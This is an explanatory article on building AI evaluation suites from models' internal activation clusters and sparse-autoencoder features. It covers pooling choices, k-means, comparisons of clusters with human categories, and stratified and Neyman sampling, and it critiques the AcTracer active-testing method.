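# Building evaluation suites from a model's internal clustering of inputs

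## What it means to build tests from a model's internal clusters

An evaluation suite is a set of inputs and scoring rules for testing an AI model. Its builders decide which kinds of input to include and how many of each, and this mix, called the test distribution, affects the score. They usually start from categories that people chose, such as school subjects or types of harm, but they could instead take the categories from the model under test. A neural network computes many internal numbers, called activations, while it processes an input, and testers can group inputs with similar activations into internal clusters. They then draw items from every cluster, or write new items for kinds of input that the suite lacks.

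Grouping inputs matters because an average score hides variation between groups. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, giving the model worked examples that matched the skill each problem needed. GPT-4 solved 53.88% of the problems overall, but its score by topic was 74.28% in prealgebra, 73.12% in algebra, 58.01% in probability, 51.10% in number theory, 41.75% in geometry, 33.70% in precalculus and 27.02% in intermediate algebra.

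GPT-4 would have scored about 70% on a suite with nine prealgebra problems for every intermediate algebra problem, and about 32% with the proportions reversed. GPT-4 is long outdated, but the same arithmetic applies to any model. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues cite the MATH figures in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* to show that a single number can obscure both where a model is weak and what a benchmark barely tests.

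Reporting scores by topic helps only to the extent that topics are the right way to divide the problems. Didolkar and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the skill behind each of 7,500 MATH training problems. It produced about 5,000 names, which it then merged into 117. So the same collection can be divided into seven groups, 117 or thousands, depending on how fine the categories are. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* that problems from separate topics can call for the same approach, such as checking a finite list of cases, while one topic can contain many approaches. If a model's strengths vary by approach, a suite with balanced topics may still overrepresent some approaches.

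### From an input to a point

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) represents all of these activations as an L × T × D array, for L layers, T tokens and D activations per token at each layer. Qwen3-8B, an open model, has 36 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer (Qwen Team, 2026, *Qwen-Scope*), so a 100-token question produces nearly 15 million activations.

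To turn this into one point, the tester picks a layer and then collapses the T token vectors h₁, h₂, … into a single vector, a step known as pooling. Three rules are common:

- Last-token pooling keeps only the vector of the final token. In most current language models each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the final position is the only one that reflects the whole text.
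- Mean pooling takes the average, (h₁ + h₂ + … ) / T.
- Max pooling takes the largest value in each of the D positions. As *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains, this preserves signals that only a few tokens carry, at the price of more sensitivity to outliers.

The result is a list of D numbers, the input's coordinates in a D-dimensional representation space. Two inputs are "similar to the model" when their points lie close together.

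All of these choices change the space. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers on 32 standard tasks for text representations and found that on nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, with average gains between 2% and 16%. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 pooling rules on three models by measuring how well a simple classifier could tell passages with a given property from passages without it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, last-token pooling averaged 0.764 and the best rule averaged 0.780. This small gap grew to between 0.042 and 0.113 on properties of medium difficulty.

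The choice between reading the prompt's tokens and reading the model's generated tokens can matter more. Wang and colleagues gave a model image captions and checked whether captions of similar-looking pictures had similar internal representations. Agreement was 0.184 when they averaged the representations over the prompt's tokens and 0.410 when they averaged over the tokens the model generated in response.

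Each combination of layer, tokens and pooling rule produces its own clustering of the inputs, so a model has no single clustering and the tester has to choose one. That choice can reintroduce human categories. For example, a tester who chooses the layer that performs best on human-labelled tasks is choosing the one that agrees best with those labels.

### Grouping the points with k-means

The usual tool for forming clusters is k-means. The tester fixes a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts from k provisional centres, often k randomly picked points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The quantity it tries to make small is

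Σⱼ Σ ‖x − μⱼ‖², where the inner sum runs over the points x in cluster j and μⱼ is that cluster's centre.

No round can increase this sum, so the procedure converges, but possibly to a mediocre solution. People therefore run it from several starting positions and keep the solution with the lowest sum.

Researchers have to choose k themselves, and they can't do it by minimizing the sum, because adding clusters can always lower it, until it reaches zero when every point is its own cluster. A common guide is the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. Goudarzi and colleagues used it to choose k between 5 and 12. They computed a signature for each solution from the size of the activations and a measure of their influence, then reduced the signatures to 20 dimensions. They ran k-means separately for each of the 40 combinations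 of eight open models and five sources of mathematics problems. In all 40, the clusters had a higher silhouette score than any of 200 random partitions with the same group sizes.

Beating random partitions is easy. K-means forms k compact groups whether or not the data have natural boundaries, so it would also beat random partitions on a shapeless cloud of points. Showing that the groups mean something takes separate evidence, which Goudarzi and colleagues looked for in further tests.

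### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single activations are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) start from the hypothesis that a network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network trained to recover those directions. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain the intuition in *Position*: a large body of text spans very many concepts, but any one sentence contains few.

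The SAE takes one activation vector x, usually that of a single token. Its encoder multiplies x by a matrix M, adds an offset b and replaces negative results with zero:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

The vector c has one number for each entry in a dictionary, and most of those numbers should be zero. Each entry i also has a direction fᵢ, and the decoder rebuilds the original vector by adding up the directions of the active entries:

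x̂ = Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ

Training adjusts M and b so as to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ |cᵢ|

The squared difference measures the reconstruction error. The sum of the cᵢ penalizes using many entries at once, and α sets the strength of the penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant, TopK, that drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of c (this k is unrelated to the number of clusters). TopK therefore avoids a side effect of the penalty, which shrinks all active values towards zero. The Qwen Team's dictionaries for Qwen3-8B hold about 64,000 entries, of which at most 50 or 100 are active for any token.

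A dictionary entry is called a feature. Features come without names, so researchers have a language model write labels for them. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used, the language model reads passages that activate a feature, proposes a description, and then uses that description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Labels are guesses, and some are poor. Among the first five features in one of their dictionaries, a label about the number 5 scored 0.57, while a label about "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that the feature tended to be slightly less active where the label predicted more activity.

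The SAE works token by token, so researchers again have to choose how to pool its activations across an item. Bohacek and colleagues average each feature's activation over all the item's tokens. The Qwen Team uses only the activations at the last token.

### Clusters and features

K-means puts each input in exactly one cluster, whereas an input activates many SAE features. Two problems from the Qwen Team illustrate the difference. One is about the percentage of someone's spools of thread that are blue, and the other is about the percentage of someone's socks that are red. K-means might put them together because the mathematics is the same, or apart because the objects differ, but it can't represent both the similarity and the difference. An SAE could in principle activate a percentage feature on both problems, a thread feature on the first, and a sock feature on the second.

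Clusters are more convenient than features for sampling because they divide a pool without overlap. Stratified sampling requires this, since it splits the pool into groups and draws a set number of items from each. Features overlap, and splitting by combinations of them quickly produces too many groups (ten features that are each either on or off already allow 1,024 combinations).

Features are better than clusters for finding kinds of input that a test suite lacks. If a tester runs k-means on only the suite's own items, every cluster contains some of those items, so finding a missing kind of input requires a wider pool for comparison. An SAE already provides a reference, because its dictionary comes from a much broader body of text and can include features that no item in the suite activates. Feature coverage measures the share of a chosen set of features that a set of inputs activates.

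*Less is Enough* (2026) offers a proof that clusters only approximate feature coverage, while an SAE measures it exactly. The proof is weaker support for features than it may seem, because it defines coverage as coverage of SAE features. It does not establish whether those features track the differences a tester should care about.

### Where the groups come from

A tester can group inputs using the tested model's own activations. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) selected test items using the last hidden layer of the network they were testing. A tester can also use embeddings, which are vectors that a different model produces to represent a text or image. Embeddings give the same groups whichever model is under test, and they remain available when a company does not expose its model's activations. A third option is to use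 human labels, such as the topics in MATH.

Test groups don't always come directly from the tested model's internal representation. Bohacek and colleagues show that evaluators can use another model's SAE when the tested model has none, but the groups then reflect the other model's representation. Didolkar and colleagues took their skill names from GPT-4's written answers, and what a model writes about a problem may not match how it computes the solution.

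The source of the clusters matters when interpreting experiments. If sampling from the tested model's internal clusters beats random sampling, the gain might come from that model's internals, or any sensible grouping might have done as well. Only a comparison with another model's embeddings and with human labels, using the same pool and number of items, can distinguish these explanations. The main objection to internal clusters also concerns their source. If the tested model fails to represent a distinction, inputs on either side of it sit together in its representation space, and its clusters cannot separate them, although another model or a person might.

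### Three jobs for a grouping

People use groupings of test inputs for different purposes, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

One purpose is to estimate an average score with fewer labels. Li and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to know how accurately a network reads its patients' scans. The hospital has plenty of scans, but finding the right answer for one may take a biopsy. A good method gives an estimate close to the true accuracy from a small number of labelled scans. Li and colleagues report that their method needs about half as many labels as random sampling.

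Finding failures is a different goal from estimating performance, and success means turning up many errors, or many distinct kinds of error, for the effort spent. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) observe that the two goals conflict, because a representative sample of an accurate model's inputs contains few failures, while a suite full of failures does not reflect how the model performs in use. Their method over-samples inputs that look likely to fail, then corrects the performance estimate for the over-sampling. It found 5 to 30 times more errors than existing sampling methods at the same suite size, with estimates of similar precision. One suite can therefore serve both goals, but only if the correction is part of its design.

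The remaining job is to check what a suite leaves out. Before the model has answered anything, the tester can list the kinds of input for which the suite has few or no items. The model may still handle an item from one of these groups well.

Suppose one kind of request makes up 0.1% of real use, and the model fails on all of it while succeeding on 90% of everything else. A random sample of 1,000 requests has a better than one-in-three chance of containing no such request. A sample without any would still estimate average accuracy almost as well, because leaving out 0.1% of use can shift the true average by at most 0.1 percentage points. But a search for failures or a check for omissions that relied on that sample would miss this kind of request.

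A suite that covers every kind of input would include rare requests, perhaps as many as common ones. With equal numbers of each, the raw score would be 45%, which doesn't reflect anyone's experience of the model. To get the average in real use, the tester has to weight each group's score by its share of use, which gives 89.9%. If nobody knows the shares, the suite still gives a score for each group, but no reliable overall score.

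### Origins

The idea of judging tests by a network's internal activity came from software engineering, where testers have long measured what share of a program's statements or branches their tests run. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, date its move to neural networks to 2017, with the introduction of neuron coverage, a family of measures of how much of a network's range of neuron activity a test set exercises. Between about 2020 and 2022, machine-learning researchers developed slice discovery, which looks for groups of inputs that share a property and on which a model does unusually badly. Nobody has to name the property beforehand. In 2025 and 2026, Bohacek and colleagues and the Qwen Team applied sparse autoencoders to benchmarks. The Qwen Team treats the set of features that a benchmark activates as its footprint and compares benchmarks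 by how much their footprints overlap.

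## Comparisons of internal clusters with human categories

Internal clusters take more work to produce than existing human labels, so a tester would have no reason to prefer them if they only reproduced human categories. Researchers have compared the two for mathematics problems, words, program code and images. Agreement ranges from almost perfect to chance level, depending on the model, the layer and the human categories the researchers choose.

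### Mathematics problems grouped by approach

Goudarzi and colleagues asked whether models group mathematics problems by topic or by the approach they use to solve them. They took 3,800 problems from five sources, with up to 200 for each topic label: 1,000 machine-generated exercises from DeepMind Mathematics, 200 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 400 other word problems from MathQA, and competition problems from MATH (1,200) and NuminaMath (1,000). Eight open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters attempted every problem, producing 30,400 solutions.

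The method, generation-replay, has two stages. The model first writes a solution, always choosing the most likely next token. The researchers then run the problem and the solution back through the model in one pass and take measurements at the reasoning tokens only, leaving out the problem statement and the final answer. For each recorded module (a component of the network) they compute three numbers:

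- The mean absolute activation, a, is the average size of the module's activations over the reasoning tokens.
- The root-mean-square activation is the square root of the average squared activation, which gives more weight to a few large values.
- The importance score is a × g, where g = ‖∇L‖ / ‖θ‖. Here θ stands for the module's parameters, and L measures how improbable the model finds its own reasoning tokens. The gradient ∇L shows how strongly L would respond to small changes in those parameters.

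A solution's signature lists these three numbers for every module. It records how active each module was but not the pattern of activations inside it, so it is coarser than a pooled activation vector. The researchers scaled each signature to length 1 before and after compressing it, then used k-means to group the signatures into 225 clusters across the 40 pairings of a model with a source. These are the clusters that beat the random partitions, but their silhouette scores averaged only 0.204 out of a possible 1, so they are not sharply separated.

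Most of the clusters did not follow topics. Goudarzi and colleagues called a cluster topic-pure if more than 70% of its solutions shared a topic label, and 83 of the 225 qualified. GSM8K accounts for 43 of those, but it has only one topic label, so all its clusters were bound to be topic-pure. In MATH and NuminaMath, only one of the 86 clusters was topic-pure. Having few clusters does not explain this, because the MATH sample has six topics of equal size, so four of each model's five clusters could have been pure.

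The same procedure did find topics when the researchers applied it to the words of the solutions. They represented each text by its word counts, with extra weight on words that few texts contain, and 81.8% of the resulting clusters were topic-pure. But this weighting favours topical vocabulary such as "triangle", so it represents the full content of the text poorly. Another model's embeddings of the solutions would have made a stronger comparison.

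Goudarzi and colleagues used two other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, to judge what the solutions in each activation cluster had in common. Each judge saw the five solutions nearest the cluster's centre. A cluster counted as coherent if the judge could name a specific approach that at least four of the five followed, and the name did more than repeat the topic label. Claude accepted 82.2% of the clusters and GPT-5.4 accepted 77.3%. The judges also saw 80 control sets, each with five random solutions from other clusters of the same source. Claude accepted 6.2% of these and GPT-5.4 accepted 11.2%.

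Under the rule about topic labels, a cluster can't pass just because it recovers a topic, but it can pass with any label narrower than the topic. The judges accepted about 90% of the GSM8K clusters, all of which were topic-pure. So 77% to 82% is not the share of clusters that group problems by approach rather than topic. The competition problems are better evidence of grouping by approach, because their clusters cut across topics and the judges accepted 70% to 78% of them.

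The control sets are also too weak a comparison. A real set contains the most typical members of one cluster, while a control set is drawn at random from the other clusters, so almost any method that groups similar solutions would beat the controls. The judges did not assess the word-based clusters, which might have passed too.

Some of the labels are very broad. One MATH cluster contains problems from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory, and its label describes turning constraints into equations, eliminating variables and solving what remains. That description would fit much of competition mathematics, but it only loosely fits one of the five example solutions, which involves counting digits and then checking divisibility.

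In the third test, the researchers kept the problem fixed and changed the approach. They wrote two paraphrases of each of 50 problems, and a total of 130 prompts requesting particular valid approaches to them. Requests for different approaches to the same problem fell into different clusters for 60% to 96% of problems, depending on the model. Paraphrases stayed in the original prompt's cluster 70% to 84% of the time in seven models, but only 48% of the time in the eighth, Mistral-7B. Seven of the eight models therefore passed both parts of the test.

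The two rates are not directly comparable because a problem counts as shifted if any two of its approach prompts land in different clusters, whereas each paraphrase counts separately. When both are counted by problem, approach prompts still change the cluster for more problems than paraphrases do. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 28% of paraphrases changed cluster, so at most 56% of problems had a paraphrase that did, while 64% of problems shifted between approach prompts. The gap is larger in the other six models that passed.

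This is good evidence that the clusters depend on how the model solves a problem. It is weaker evidence about how the model represents the problem itself, because the signatures cover only the text the model generated. When asked for a different approach, the model generates different text, which can move the same problem to another cluster. The clusters may therefore group outputs more than inputs. A tester could still sample from them, but would first have to generate and replay a solution for every candidate item.

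Goudarzi and colleagues infer that a benchmark with balanced topics can miss the distinction that matters for the model. They did not compare accuracy across clusters or build a benchmark balanced by approach, and they leave to future work whether such a benchmark would expose weaknesses that topic scores hide. They also caution that the clusters are not a unique taxonomy and that human audits should supplement the model judges.

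### Different mechanisms within one task

Human categories can also be too coarse. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) studies circuits, small subsets of a model's internal connections that are enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. Researchers usually look for one circuit per task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or recalling which object is in which box. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task.

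In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants across three models did each variant's circuit also work on the other. In another 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own variant, where 1 means it fully matches the model's behaviour, but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Few testers would think to divide a recall test by position in the list. But the circuits for all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants worked in both directions, so some visible differences between inputs hardly affect how models process them.

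Rai and colleagues then clustered individual examples by how much each connection contributed to the answer, without using task labels. The clusters' circuits behaved differently, and the researchers treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms. The clusters would not necessarily help a tester, since a model can be equally accurate with two different mechanisms.

### Words and code

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with human judgments from classic psychology experiments, in which people rated how well 1,049 items, such as "robin" or "chair", fit 34 categories, such as "bird" or "furniture". Shani and colleagues ran k-means on each model's representations of the items and scored how well the clusters matched the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical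 groupings.

The models scored about 0.55 for agreement with human categories. This is a best case, because the researchers used the layer that agreed most with people and set the number of clusters to the number of human categories. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, which give a word the same vector in every context, came close to modern models. Broad agreement with people therefore does not require a capable model, and a tester could get much the same groups without examining the internals of the model under test.

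Agreement was much weaker on how typical each item is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector of its category's name, and compared this with human ratings of typicality. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most text-generating models.

They also conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Their measure adds a term for the sizes of the clusters to a term for the spread of points around cluster centres, and the model clusters scored better on it than human categories did. But they computed the spread in the model's own representation space. The model clusters came from k-means, which works by minimizing that spread, so human categories had little chance of scoring better.

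Most clusters can also match a human category even when many categories have no matching cluster. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) sorted tokens from 30,000 code snippets into 350 clusters, using the activations of CodeBERT, a model for program code. They compared the clusters with syntactic labels from a parser. In 328 clusters, at least 90% of the tokens shared a label, but only half of the labels had such a cluster. A tester who sampled from every cluster would therefore have no group devoted to any of the remaining labels.

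### Images

*No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2023) introduces a set of generated pictures of simple objects that vary independently in shape, texture, colour and number, with ten values for each. The pictures therefore have four equally valid groupings, and a single set of ten clusters can match only one of them.

K-means on the representations of DINOv2, a vision network trained on 142 million images without labels, recovered shape with 98.1% accuracy. It recovered the other three attributes, including colour, with only 11.6% to 12.8% accuracy, close to chance. With MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, k-means recovered colour with 64.7% accuracy and shape with only 13.5%. A suite that sampled evenly from DINOv2's clusters would balance the shapes but would not control the mix of colours. If a model's failures depended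 on colour, these clusters would help no more than random sampling.

Internal clusters can also differ from human categories in their level of detail. In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) clustered 26 image datasets using networks trained only on ImageNet. On photographs of 10,000 plant and animal species, the clusters captured much of the information in broad biological groups but at most 10% of that in the species labels. On photographs of house numbers, the clusters seemed to follow the colour and font of the digits more than which digit it was.

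Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, report closer agreement, but on an easier question. They grouped 50 image categories, such as "wolf" and "leopard", by how often a simple classifier confused them using a small network's representations. The groups largely matched broader human categories such as "large carnivores". Because the images were already sorted by human labels, this shows that the network places related human categories near each other, but leaves open whether it would find those categories on its own.

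### How layer and pooling change the clusters

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, clustered 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, using the representation of the prompt's last token across the layers of several models. They used the adjusted Rand index, another score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well the clusters matched the subjects. When the prompt contained only the question, the score stayed below 0.27. With five worked examples in the prompt, it reached 0.82 near the start of Llama 3 8B. MMLU supplies only five such examples per subject, so prompts on the same subject shared examples, which probably accounts for part of the rise.

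With examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B had 60 to 70 clusters in the first half of the network and between 10 and 20 after layer 16. When Doimo and colleagues fine-tuned models on MMLU questions, the clusters in late layers matched the answer letter (A, B, C or D). A tester who sampled from those clusters would balance the answer letters in the suite but would not control its subjects.

Clusters from very early layers may reflect spelling more than meaning. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) clustered words in seven older models and found that the lower layers mostly grouped them by spelling, such as a shared ending. Grammar and meaning became more prominent in the middle and higher layers. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) measured how many of an input's nearest neighbours stay the same from one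 layer to the next. In text-generating models, neighbourhoods became more stable towards the later layers, so clusters are more likely to differ between two adjacent early layers than between two adjacent late ones.

The layer that best matches human categories can also change during training. Shani and colleagues found that it moved from layer 29 to layer 23 across 57 training checkpoints of OLMo-7B. Fine-tuning can change the clusters too. After Sharma and colleagues trained CodeBERT to label syntax, the share of syntactic labels with their own cluster rose from 50% to 76%. To compare successive versions of a model on the same groups, a tester would have to take the groups from one version, so they would not be the other version's own clusters.

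*LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) describes relying on a single layer as brittle, because different layers work best for different tasks, and reports that combining a few strong layers makes the results less sensitive to the choice of layer.

The choice of pooling rule also affects the clusters. Koterwa and Świtała (2025), in *Enhancing BERTopic with Intermediate Layer Representations*, tried 18 combinations of layers and pooling rules for sorting documents into topics, and none was best on all three of their collections. On United Nations speeches, switching from mean to max pooling at the network's input layer raised the share of distinct words among the topics' top words from 0.556 to 0.886, but lowered a score for how well the words within each topic belong together from 0.070 to 0.039. Removing common words such as "the" changed which combination was best in nearly every case.

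### How many clusters

The number of clusters determines which distinctions can appear, and the usual ways of choosing it are unreliable. When Goudarzi and colleagues clustered the MATH solutions, they used the silhouette score to choose the number and got five for all eight models. Five was the lowest number they allowed, so the result may reflect that limit. With only five clusters for 1,200 competition problems, narrow approaches are also unlikely to form their own clusters.

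Sajjad and colleagues tried to choose the number of clusters with the silhouette score and the elbow method, which identifies the point after which adding clusters brings little improvement. Neither gave reliable results, so they chose 1,000 clusters by judgement, and they report similar findings with other values. Sharma and colleagues found no clear elbow either.

Lowe and colleagues are more positive about the silhouette score, which correlated strongly with agreement between clusters and human labels across their image datasets and networks. The score is therefore useful for recovering human categories without labelling anything. A tester who hopes internal clusters will reveal something other than human categories has less reason to use it to choose the number of clusters.

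Choosing the wrong number of clusters can also produce a spurious finding. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a claim that when many language models write a metaphor about time, their answers fall into two clusters. Every clustering method in the new analysis selected more than two. When a language model labelled each answer by what it compared time to, one comparison dominated and there were many rarer ones. A tester who used only two clusters could not sample those rare answers separately.

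## Sampling from every cluster to estimate a score

A tester with thousands of questions may be able to grade only 100 answers. The tester can draw those 100 questions at random from the whole pool (uniform sampling) or draw some from each cluster (stratified sampling). Both methods estimate the model's average score on the pool, and each graded answer counts as one label.

### The estimate and its variance

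Suppose cluster h holds a share Wₕ of the pool and the model's error rate in that cluster is pₕ. Its error rate on the whole pool is then p = Σₕ Wₕpₕ. The tester draws mₕ items at random from each cluster, grades the answers and finds an observed error rate p̂ₕ. The estimate for the pool weights each cluster by its share:

p̂ = Σₕ Wₕp̂ₕ

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible draws equals p. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof. Every item in a cluster has the same chance of selection, so p̂ₕ averages to pₕ and the weighted sum averages to p. The proof holds for any fixed numbers of draws that give each cluster at least one, and for any division of the pool, even a random one, so poor clusters do not bias the estimate.

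The clusters do affect how much the estimate varies from draw to draw. When the pool is much larger than the sample, its variance is approximately

Σₕ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / mₕ

The term pₕ(1 − pₕ) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result in cluster h. It is largest when the model fails half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The square root of the whole sum is the standard error, which indicates how far a typical estimate falls from the truth.

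Under proportional allocation, each cluster's share of the M labels equals its share of the pool. The variance is then Σₕ Wₕpₕ(1 − pₕ) / M, compared with p(1 − p) / M for uniform sampling. The difference between the two is

Σₕ Wₕ(pₕ − p)² / M

This gain is the spread of the clusters' error rates around the average, divided by the number of labels. If every cluster has the same error rate, proportional sampling gains nothing, but it never does worse than uniform sampling, apart from small effects of rounding and pool size. Clusters that are compact, meaningful to people, or faithful to how the model computes its answers help here only to the extent that these properties make error rates differ.

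Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, also takes account of how much the results vary within each cluster. It sets mₕ in proportion to Wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), and no other allocation gives a lower variance for the same clusters. But the formula requires the error rates the tester is trying to measure, so the tester has to guess them or estimate them as testing proceeds.

### A worked example

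Suppose a pool has three clusters and the tester can afford 100 labels:

| Cluster | Share of pool | Error rate | Labels, proportional | Labels, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 2% | 70 | 44 |
| B | 25% | 20% | 25 | 45 |
| C | 5% | 60% | 5 | 11 |

The true error rate is 0.70 × 2% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.05 × 60% = 9.4%. The standard error is about 2.9 percentage points under uniform sampling, 2.6 under proportional allocation and 2.2 under Neyman allocation. Uniform sampling would need about 130 labels to match the precision of the proportional sample and 172 to match that of the Neyman sample. Cluster C holds only 5% of the pool but accounts for two-thirds of the gain from proportional allocation, because its error rate is far from the average.

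If the tester instead drew equal numbers from the three clusters and left out the weights, the reported error rate would be about 27%, nearly three times the true rate. With the weights, equal draws give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 2.5 points. A bad allocation can give a larger standard error than sampling without clusters. If the tester expected most of the uncertainty to be in cluster C and drew 80 items from it and 10 from each of the others, the standard error would rise to 4.4 points.

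The gains are smaller when the clusters' error rates differ less. With two equal clusters whose error rates are 40% and 60%, proportional allocation lowers the variance by only 4%. GPT-4's accuracy on the seven MATH topics ranged from 27% to 74%, but sampling proportionally from each topic would still lower the variance by only about 12% if the topics were equally common. About 88 labels would then give the same precision as 100 from simple random sampling.

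Stratified sampling with at least one draw per cluster also guarantees that small clusters appear in the sample. If a cluster holds 0.5% of a large pool, 100 uniform draws miss it with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Including small clusters matters more for finding failures than for estimating the average, and one label gives little information about a cluster's own error rate.

### How AcTracer works

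Methods that use information about a model to decide which items to label are known as active testing. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *AcTracer*, built one around the tested model's own clusters. It has six steps:

1. The model reads every prompt in the pool. AcTracer records the activations at a middle layer, such as layer 16 of 32, just before the model generates its first token. It then compresses them by keeping the directions in which the points vary most.
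2. AcTracer tries different numbers of clusters and chooses one with the elbow method.
3. It forms the clusters with balanced k-means, a version of k-means that makes all clusters the same size.
4. It labels two items from each cluster, then assigns the remaining labels one at a time according to how variable each cluster's results have been so far.
5. Within the chosen cluster, it picks the item that brings the labelled items' distribution of output confidence closest to that of the whole cluster. Output confidence comes from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it generated.
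6. It averages the results in each cluster and weights them by cluster size.

For the fourth step, AcTracer gives each cluster k a score and labels the next item from the cluster with the highest one:

Bₖ = (wₖ / Tₖ)(σ̂ₖ + 2β / √Tₖ)

Here wₖ is the cluster's size, Tₖ is the number of labels it has so far, and σ̂ₖ is the standard deviation of its results. Under Neyman allocation, wₖσₖ / Tₖ is the same for every cluster, so repeatedly adding a label to the cluster with the highest ratio moves the sample towards that allocation. The β term favours clusters with few labels, where σ̂ₖ is unreliable. For example, if a cluster has only two labels and both answers are correct, σ̂ₖ is zero even if the model fails on many other items in the cluster.

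This extra term appears large enough to cancel most of the benefit. Huang and colleagues set β to √log(2n^4.5) for a budget of n labels, which is about 4.6 when n is 100. In a cluster with 10 labels, the extra term is then 2.9, while the standard deviation of right-or-wrong results is at most about 0.5. With these numbers, a cluster where the model fails half the time would get only about a tenth more labels than one where it never fails. Under Neyman allocation, the cluster without failures would get almost none. AcTracer's allocation should therefore stay close to equal, which is also proportional because its clusters are all the same size.

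### What the AcTracer experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested five open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2, Code Llama, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, exams, mathematics, truthfulness and programming, and scored one dataset in two ways, which gave 32 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they labelled between 5% and 50% of the dataset, took the median relative error over ten runs, and calculated the area under the curve of error against percentage labelled. AcTracer had the smallest area in 26 of the 32 combinations, compared with five other methods. Those five did not include uniform sampling, so the experiments don't directly measure how many labels AcTracer saves over it.

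Three of the six exceptions were on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Huang and colleagues suggest that AcTracer's compressed activations may not capture truthfulness in every model, or that a model's confidence may not track its truthfulness.

They also removed or changed one part of the method at a time:

- With the number of clusters fixed at eight, the error rose by 33% on average for Llama 3 and by 128% for Code Llama, with the other models in between. This was the most important part.
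- Choosing the next cluster at random made the estimates worse in 26 of 32 combinations, typically by about 11%. Since the scoring rule mostly evens out the labels, this gain may come from avoiding a lopsided sample more than from finding variable clusters.
- Picking items at random within clusters more than doubled the error for Code Llama on the HumanEval programming problems, but lowered it in several other combinations.
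- Using the last layer instead of the middle one increased the error by about 22% on average.

Some of these figures look like copying errors. For Phi-4, the results for random selection are identical to those for the last layer in all eight tasks. For Llama 3, the results for random selection match those of a different experiment, on Llama 2 and Code Llama, in seven of eight tasks. The figures for a fixed number of clusters do not have this problem.

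### Bias and cost

Liu and colleagues object that AcTracer's estimate is not unbiased. The proof that stratified sampling is unbiased requires every item in a cluster to have the same chance of selection, and AcTracer breaks this condition by choosing items to match a distribution of confidence. If confidence predicts errors well, the chosen items will represent the cluster better than random ones would. If it doesn't, the method may keep selecting items that are easier or harder than the rest, and repeating the test will not average out the resulting bias.

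Choosing which clusters to label from based on earlier results can also bias the estimate. Suppose the model fails on 10% of a cluster and the tester stops sampling there if the first two answers are correct. That happens 81% of the time, and the tester then records an error rate of zero. Otherwise the tester keeps sampling and ends up near 10%, so the average estimate is far too low. AcTracer's large extra term limits this bias because it keeps new labels going to every cluster.

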